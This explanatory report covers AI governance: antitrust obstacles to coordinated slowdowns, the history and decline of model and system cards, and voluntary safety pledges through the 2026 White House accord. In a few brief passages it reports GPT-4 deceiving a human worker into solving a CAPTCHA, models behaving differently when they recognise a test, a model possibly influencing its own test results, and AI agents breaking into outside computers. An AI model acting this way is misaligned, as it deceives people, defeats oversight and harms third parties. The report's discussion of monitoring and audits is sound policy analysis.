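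Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an accepted defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years in court to find out, and a winning plaintiff can collect three times its damages.

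*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests a way around the per se rule. Courts sometimes judge ethical standards set by professional bodies, like those for doctors and lawyers, by the rule of reason instead. To qualify, a standard must correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work, and must not directly affect price or output. A similar body for AI could forbid its members to build unsafe systems. The paper claims only that the argument is plausible, and the condition about output looks hard to meet if the standard stops a company from releasing a model.

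European law poses a similar difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restrictions are indispensable and competition remains. Developers would have to argue that delaying a model counts as progress because the delay makes it safer.

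These worries became less theoretical in September 2026, when plaintiffs sued four developers after several chief executives had called for slower development. The plaintiffs claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about what executives say in public, even though filing it doesn't prove that an agreement existed.

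### Exemptions, guidance and overstated fears

That month, Amodei requested a waiver only for "certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The requests met with suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objected that companies were seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made much the same complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,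 called the request a ruse.

Other critics think developers exaggerate the legal danger. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver, and said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. In mid-September he said none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. If antitrust law had been the main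 obstacle to cooperation, a developer would probably have asked for a meeting by then.

These critics are persuasive about sharing warnings and testing models together, but they don't show that a binding pause would be lawful. Legal uncertainty may also discourage cooperation that a court would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, suggests that antitrust concerns may prevent similar work on unreleased models. But the companies also had good reason to keep unreleased models from a competitor, so the example is weak evidence that the law deterred them.

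Official guidance could settle some of the easier questions. The two agencies published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until 24 April, PYMNTS reported. Woodward said in September that the government was considering whether to extend its cybersecurity guidance to AI. Companies can also ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but this often takes months, which is too long when researchers need to discuss an urgent danger, according to an article in Just Security. A separate law on joint research ventures offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

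Guidance was still the favoured answer in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views. Most welcomed it but opposed a formal exemption. One said that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that if they accept safety as an excuse, other industries will soon offer their own.

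Guidance would not give developers complete protection, because it describes only what the federal agencies intend to do. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, although, according to Mondaq, a court might find the agencies' view persuasive. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop when its model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring with one another. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

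## Model cards and system cards

A developer can publish facts about its own model without any agreement with its rivals, so antitrust law rarely restricts model cards and system cards. These documents began as a way to reveal unfair errors in narrow models, and since 2023 the leading developers have also used them to report dangerous abilities. Developers still largely decide how much to publish and when, and several published less in 2025 than in 2024.

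### The original proposal

In the 2010s, companies that adopted someone else's machine-learning model usually learned little about where the model worked and where it failed. Often the first to discover a failure were the people it affected. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

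Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a remedy, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. Nearly all of them worked at Google. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, and suggested that developers publish a card of one or two pages with each model. It would have nine sections:

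- model details, such as who built the model, when, and which version it is;
- intended use, including uses for which the model is unsuitable;
- factors that may affect performance, such as the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting;
- metrics, or how the developer measures errors;
- evaluation data;
- training data;
- quantitative analyses, with separate results for each group of people and for combinations of groups;
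- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

The separate results for each group matter most. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated them on a model that judges whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They tested it on a public collection of celebrity photographs, sorted by age and gender, and calculated several error rates. These included the false discovery rate, which is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false negative rate, which is the share of real smiles that the model misses.

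The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so the model often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate.

An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose the model labels 1,000 photographs as smiling, and 100 of them show older men. If 14 of those 100 labels are wrong, and 45 of the other 900 are wrong, the overall error rate is 5.9 per cent, close to the 5 per cent rate for everyone else. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that the model was wrong about older men nearly three times as often.

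The breakdown also helps a buyer decide what to use the model for. An app that picks out cheerful holiday photographs can tolerate a few mistakes, but Mitchell and colleagues ruled out using the model to judge people's emotions. They also disclosed that their test photographs had no labels for skin type, so the test could have missed errors of the kind Buolamwini found.

Their second example was a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed. The fifth version was much fairer. Mitchell and colleagues thought a card with every release might have helped the tool's developers catch the problem earlier.

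"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". It said cards were unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon, and recommended outside audits as well. It also let companies leave out proprietary details about training, and training later became the subject on which developers disclose least.

### From model card to system card

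A smile detector does one job, but people use a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 to write software, discuss their health or draft a speech. No list of intended uses could cover everything people do with it. The model's behaviour also depends on the filters, instructions and monitoring that the company adds, so a useful document has to describe the whole system.

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, which is about 60 pages long, on the day it released the model in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model for dangerous behaviour. The card shows answers from an early version beside those from the finished one to show what OpenAI's safety training had changed. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found that it could not do so effectively. In one exercise, however,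 the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight.

OpenAI disclosed more about what GPT-4 might do wrong than about how it had built the model. In the technical report published with the system card, the company withheld GPT-4's size, design, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety.

By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a system card could exceed 200 pages. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported tests of the model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, to deceive its testers and to automate AI research. Anthropic also disclosed that it had relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and that its engineers had used the model to repair the software that tested it. It acknowledged that using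 the model this way could let a badly behaved model influence its own results.

| | Proposed model card | GPT-4 system card (2023) | Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two pages | About 60 pages | More than 200 pages |
| Main content | Intended uses and errors by group | Harmful answers, outside testing, effects of safety training | Dangerous abilities, deception, safeguards |
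| Who writes it | The developer | The developer, drawing on outside testers | The developer, drawing on outside testers |
| When it appears | With the model | On release day | On release day |

When a developer publishes a card on release day, outsiders cannot use it to raise objections before the model reaches the public. Outside testers may see the model earlier, but the developer chooses them and decides how to describe their findings.

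### Is disclosure improving?

The best measure of the trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public and award one point for each satisfactory answer. The questions cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately, and the company can contest the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third and most recent edition.

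| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline, because the researchers changed the test. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 55 were new. Some of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also included four companies for the first time, and all of them scored below average.

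According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 per cent of those contacted in 2025 did. When a company refused, the researchers looked for the information themselves. These companies scored about half as much as those that reported, partly because the researchers had no way to find some of the facts.

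Even so, some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Some disclosures also shrank in ways that don't depend on how anyone scored the answers. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and software detect misuse and when it suspends or bans users. Its card for o3, a 2025 model, contains much less on the subject.

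Companies also disclose more about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked, and only IBM released enough material for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Companies attract customers by publishing good results on ability tests, but disclosing a risk may help someone sue them.

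Competition discourages disclosure more directly. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence, stating that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help rivals work out its methods.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model had cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect. Like Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third, IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which need to know what they are building on. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little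 from a very good one.

Outside the large companies, many models have no card at all. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, although these accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. The researchers used software to search the cards for keywords that identify each section:

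| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded models' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers evidently found it easier to describe how they trained a model than to explain where it fails. Software automatically filled in most of the sections on environmental impact. Keyword searches can miss text under an unusual heading, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a smaller check of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture, but only about 20 per cent covered how people could interpret its decisions.

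### The late and missing cards of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but did not publish a model card with it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any then available. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that description.

Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. Google promised to publish a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon, and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

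Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explained that the company published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Under that rule, the public could use a model for weeks before any report was due. A company could also postpone the report by keeping the "experimental" label, even though the label made no difference to the risk for users.

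When the card came out, experts including Wildeford still found too little in it to assess the model's risks. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw evidence of a "race to the bottom" as companies hurried models to market. The late publication is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it, since disagreement among staff about what to disclose could also delay a card.

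In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, according to Fortune (2025). They asked the company to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Their definition would have closed the gap between an experimental and a full release, but the lawmakers had no power to impose it.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument has some merit, because a weaker model is less likely to bring a new danger if a stronger one from the same company has already passed its safety tests. The White House promise also covered only models more powerful than the existing state of the art.

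But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some models already on sale, and developers building products on it needed to know how it failed, whether or not OpenAI had a stronger model. A less capable model can also have worse safeguards. Under OpenAI's reasoning, an AI company can excuse itself from reporting, because it decides both where the frontier lies and whether its model has reached it.

Meta's card for Llama 4 that spring was about as brief as Google's, and researchers criticised it too. None of the three companies faced a formal penalty.

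### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now generally publish a long system card on the day they release a major model. Google usually publishes a shorter model card and reports its tests for dangerous capabilities separately. Anthropic has also moved part of its reasoning about danger into separate Risk Reports. A reader may therefore need several documents to learn what a developer knows about one model.

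Large developers also have less freedom to skip the report. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a report by the time a new frontier model becomes available. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can't exempt a model just because the company has a better one. European law requires less public disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data but little else.

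### Disclosure without a duty to act

A system card on its own is only a public record of what the developer found and what it decided to do. A developer could report in a card that its model helps amateurs plan cyberattacks and still release the model without breaking any commitment in the card. A safety framework may require stronger safeguards or a delay in that case.

Disclosure also works less well if the tests are unreliable, because a developer could publish every result in good faith and still mislead readers. Rost compares frontier models with the software that some American judges consult in sentencing. The software's maker keeps its method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess the method if a court ordered its disclosure. A frontier model that behaves better when it recognises a test is harder to assess, because even full access to the model and its training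 records may not show how it will behave in use. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, but it fits the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### How disclosure can still change behaviour

Preparing a card can affect a company before anyone outside reads it. Somebody has to run the tests, explain poor results and get the text approved, which gives safety staff a reason to raise problems before the launch. Wan and colleagues report that the 2024 index led some companies to set up internal processes for disclosure. Employees can also compare the published card with what they saw at work and expose false statements.

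There is some evidence that customers notice documentation. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of similar models left unchanged. Average weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent in one batch of 16 models, but the cards had no clear effect on the other 26, perhaps because that test overlapped with Thanksgiving. The trial was small and did not test whether people avoid models with bad safety records. IBM, which promotes its models to businesses as trustworthy, presumably expects openness to increase sales.

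Researchers can use a card to repeat a developer's tests or notice which tests are missing, and they can also embarrass companies into answering their questions. Of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about their precautions by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed some precautions, partly because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is inexact. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also credited the index with helping to raise scores, but that influence was fragile, as most companies declined to take part the following year.

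Voluntary disclosure can forestall regulation, but its most lasting effect may be to make later legislation easier. Officials can more easily require a report that companies already know how to write, and a company that has published one for years can hardly claim that doing so is impossible. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on the first index for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

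## Pledges to governments, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

AI developers have made three major pledges to governments, the first to the White House in 2023, the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and the third at the White House in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. In the first, Google promised to publish reports such as model cards, which is partly why critics could call its 2025 model card late.

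Of the three pledges, only the Seoul one contained a deadline when companies signed it. Ten of its sixteen original signatories met the deadline, if a draft counts. No official body inspects companies for compliance with any of them, and a company that breaks a pledge faces no set penalty.

### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

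1. have their own staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell when AI has produced a sound or image;
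6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The third requires a company to run a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its weights, and a company without one has broken the promise. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, which almost any large company could claim to do. The eighth commits them to work that was already their business.

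The companies agreed to start immediately but set no completion dates. The commitments last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. Biden's officials called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said the country would need new laws. In comments published three days later, Michael Depp, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, agreed that moving beyond voluntary frameworks would take an act of Congress (CNAS, 2023).

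Congress has not passed a law that would end the 2023 White House commitments, and they outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. California's Senate Bill 53 covers some of the same issues, but it is unclear whether a state law would end any of the commitments.

### A promise about future models

Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. The companies therefore did not promise red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws or safety reports for the models that millions of people were using that summer.

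Companies that were behind benefited most from the limit. A developer whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could release a new model equal to GPT-4 without testing it or reporting on it, and without breaking its commitments.

The White House changed the wording in September, when eight companies joined, most of them not competing for the lead. Wang and colleagues point out that new models were now compared with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Cohere, for example, would have to issue a report whenever it outdid its own best model, even if OpenAI's was better. It would still not have to issue one for a smaller, cheaper model that many more people might use.

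The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean the frontier as of July 2023, in which case the promise covers more models every year, and OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1 in 2025 because that model was more capable than GPT-4. It could also mean the frontier at the time of each release, in which case the promise covers only models more capable than any already released, and OpenAI did not owe one. The White House appointed nobody to decide which reading applied, so each company could choose the one that suited it.

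The fifth commitment also has a gap, because companies promised to mark only the output of systems introduced after they had developed a watermark. A company that never finished developing one would not have to mark any output.

### Public evidence that companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the document. Public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports its model's limitations and whether it publishes safety evaluations. The researchers used only material that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. They gave a company one point for each indicator with enough evidence.

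Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements. If two researchers with the same documents differed on about a quarter of the scores, companies could differ in good faith about what they had promised.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 per cent and Microsoft with 73 per cent. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent. Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

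| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither earned the points automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
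| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements to share private information with the US government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
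| Model-weight security | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for model-weight security because they score Palantir inconsistently. In their summary, they count Palantir among 11 companies with no points, which gives an average of 17 per cent. In their detailed scores, they give it full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Model-weight security ranks last among the commitments on either figure.

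A zero means that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its weights. For example, OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats, but it may have a programme for this that it hasn't described publicly. But secrecy is unlikely to explain all the zeros on security, because at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators.

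The zeros on rewards for reporting flaws are harder to excuse, since a reward attracts nobody if the company keeps it secret. Salesforce cited its existing reward programme as proof that it had kept this promise, but it got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Some companies scored low because certain commitments fit them poorly. Several signatories mostly used other companies' models and had few model weights of their own to protect. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

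Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps, so a point doesn't prove that it behaved well, either. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Companies published information about their models' abilities more readily than about safety tests, as they did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which similarly suggests that they met the commitments that already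 suited them.

The researchers recommended that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its promises. If every company published such a report, outsiders would not have to guess what a zero means.

### The Seoul commitments

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four major developers also agreed to let officials test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the country's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

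On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The British government added more organisations in February 2025, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

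Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the following summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording. A company had to:

- assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples;
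- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached one;
- assign staff and resources to the work.

If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks with if-then commitments of this kind. The Seoul pledge turned the practice of these few developers into an international promise. The signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments almost word for word as "current best practices".

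The scope was wider than in July 2023. It covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a model that only matched GPT-4 would have counted. A company whose models were clearly less capable could still argue that it had no frontier model and therefore nothing for a framework to cover.

The main weakness is that companies choose their own thresholds. They promised to take advice from "trusted actors", including their governments as appropriate, but no government has to approve the thresholds. If one company set its threshold at a model that can design a new virus without help, it would not have to add safeguards to a model that guides a trained biologist through making a known virus. A stricter company would stop at that point, and both would be keeping the pledge.

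Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons. They promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the pledge, but they can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. They should share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Each company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its compliance, so a company can meet this requirement by saying that it involves no outsiders.

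Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would seek mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Tech Monitor (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Who met the Seoul deadline

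By about the time of the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most seven of the ten. Several of those seven appeared in the last days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline mattered.

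METR's 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks included those ten and two from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen companies. It included none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Some of these six may not have considered themselves frontier developers. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit.

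xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no such excuse, because it was building models to compete with OpenAI's. It published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, so it did not cover Grok 3, which xAI launched a week later. Critics also complained that xAI had not explained how it would choose and apply safeguards, although the Seoul pledge called for exactly that.

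xAI promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. That date passed without an announcement, as the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out. In July xAI released Grok 4, a much more capable model, still without a finished framework. It finally published one on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit and more than three months after its own deadline.

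xAI could argue that its draft had satisfied the Seoul pledge, since the signatories had not agreed how complete a framework must be. But a draft that leaves out the models a company is about to sell does little to manage their risks. The delay brought xAI bad publicity and no formal penalty, and it did not hold back a product. Finishing the framework before Grok 4 would have taken staff time, and perhaps some delay to the launch, while xAI was trying to catch up with its rivals. Competition is therefore a plausible reason for the lateness, but Anthropic and OpenAI faced similar pressure and already had frameworks in place.

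### The White House accord of September 2026

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of AMD, another chipmaker, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both earlier pledges.

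The accord followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. It is one page long and covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and companies must also make sure models do not hack into technical systems "in unintended ways".

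The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes a separate check. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator, and it must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

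Suppose a developer forbids its coding agent to connect to outside computers. Software that raises an alarm when it detects a forbidden connection would be part of the first layer. The internal team might stage a connection to test the alarm, and the outside auditor would run its own test. If the alarm failed, the board committee would hear about it and have to make sure engineers repaired it.

Large companies already oversee their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. For companies listed on American stock exchanges, however, the law requires an outside audit, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The accord adds neither safeguard to AI auditing.

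### What the accord omits

The outside auditor has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. The auditor can therefore pass controls that were designed to be weak, as long as they work as designed. The chemical industry's auditors had a similar task after 2005 and achieved little.

The signatories could correct this by agreeing on how strict the controls should be. They promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but they have not accepted a common method of testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also did not agree to a common auditor appointed by the government. Auditors who want to be hired again may hesitate to be stricter than competing auditors.

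The four layers include no capability thresholds and no promise to delay or withdraw a model. A company that discovers a serious problem must ensure that someone fixes it, but it may keep training and selling the model in the meantime. The Seoul signatories had promised to stop in the extreme case. Five of the accord's six signatories, all but Nvidia, were among the original sixteen at Seoul, so the Seoul promise still applies to them on paper.

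Reports under the four layers go to the board committee. Companies did not promise to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. Outsiders may therefore learn even less about compliance than Wang and colleagues could about the 2023 commitments, which included public reporting.

### Reactions to the accord

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. Hindustan Times reported that he also saw it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

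Others were less impressed with the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A commentary in Newsweek argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI, according to Newsroom America (2026). The critics have a strong case on enforcement, but the accord may still have some effect if company staff or journalists can point out that a company never hired an auditor or that its committee never met.

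The accord also fits the idea that companies use voluntary rules to forestall regulation. The Western Journal, a conservative news site, described its purpose partly as "trying to avoid the heavy hand of regulation". In 2023 the White House presented voluntary commitments as a step towards laws it said were necessary, whereas the 2026 signatories conceded only that "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops. The president opposed a federal law in 2026, so companies had less need to head one off and may have been more concerned about Congress, the states and public anger.

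### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. According to CNA, the White House then announced a date for each layer:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By the same day, it is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor.
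- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim to" have its board committee meet and review compliance with the accord.

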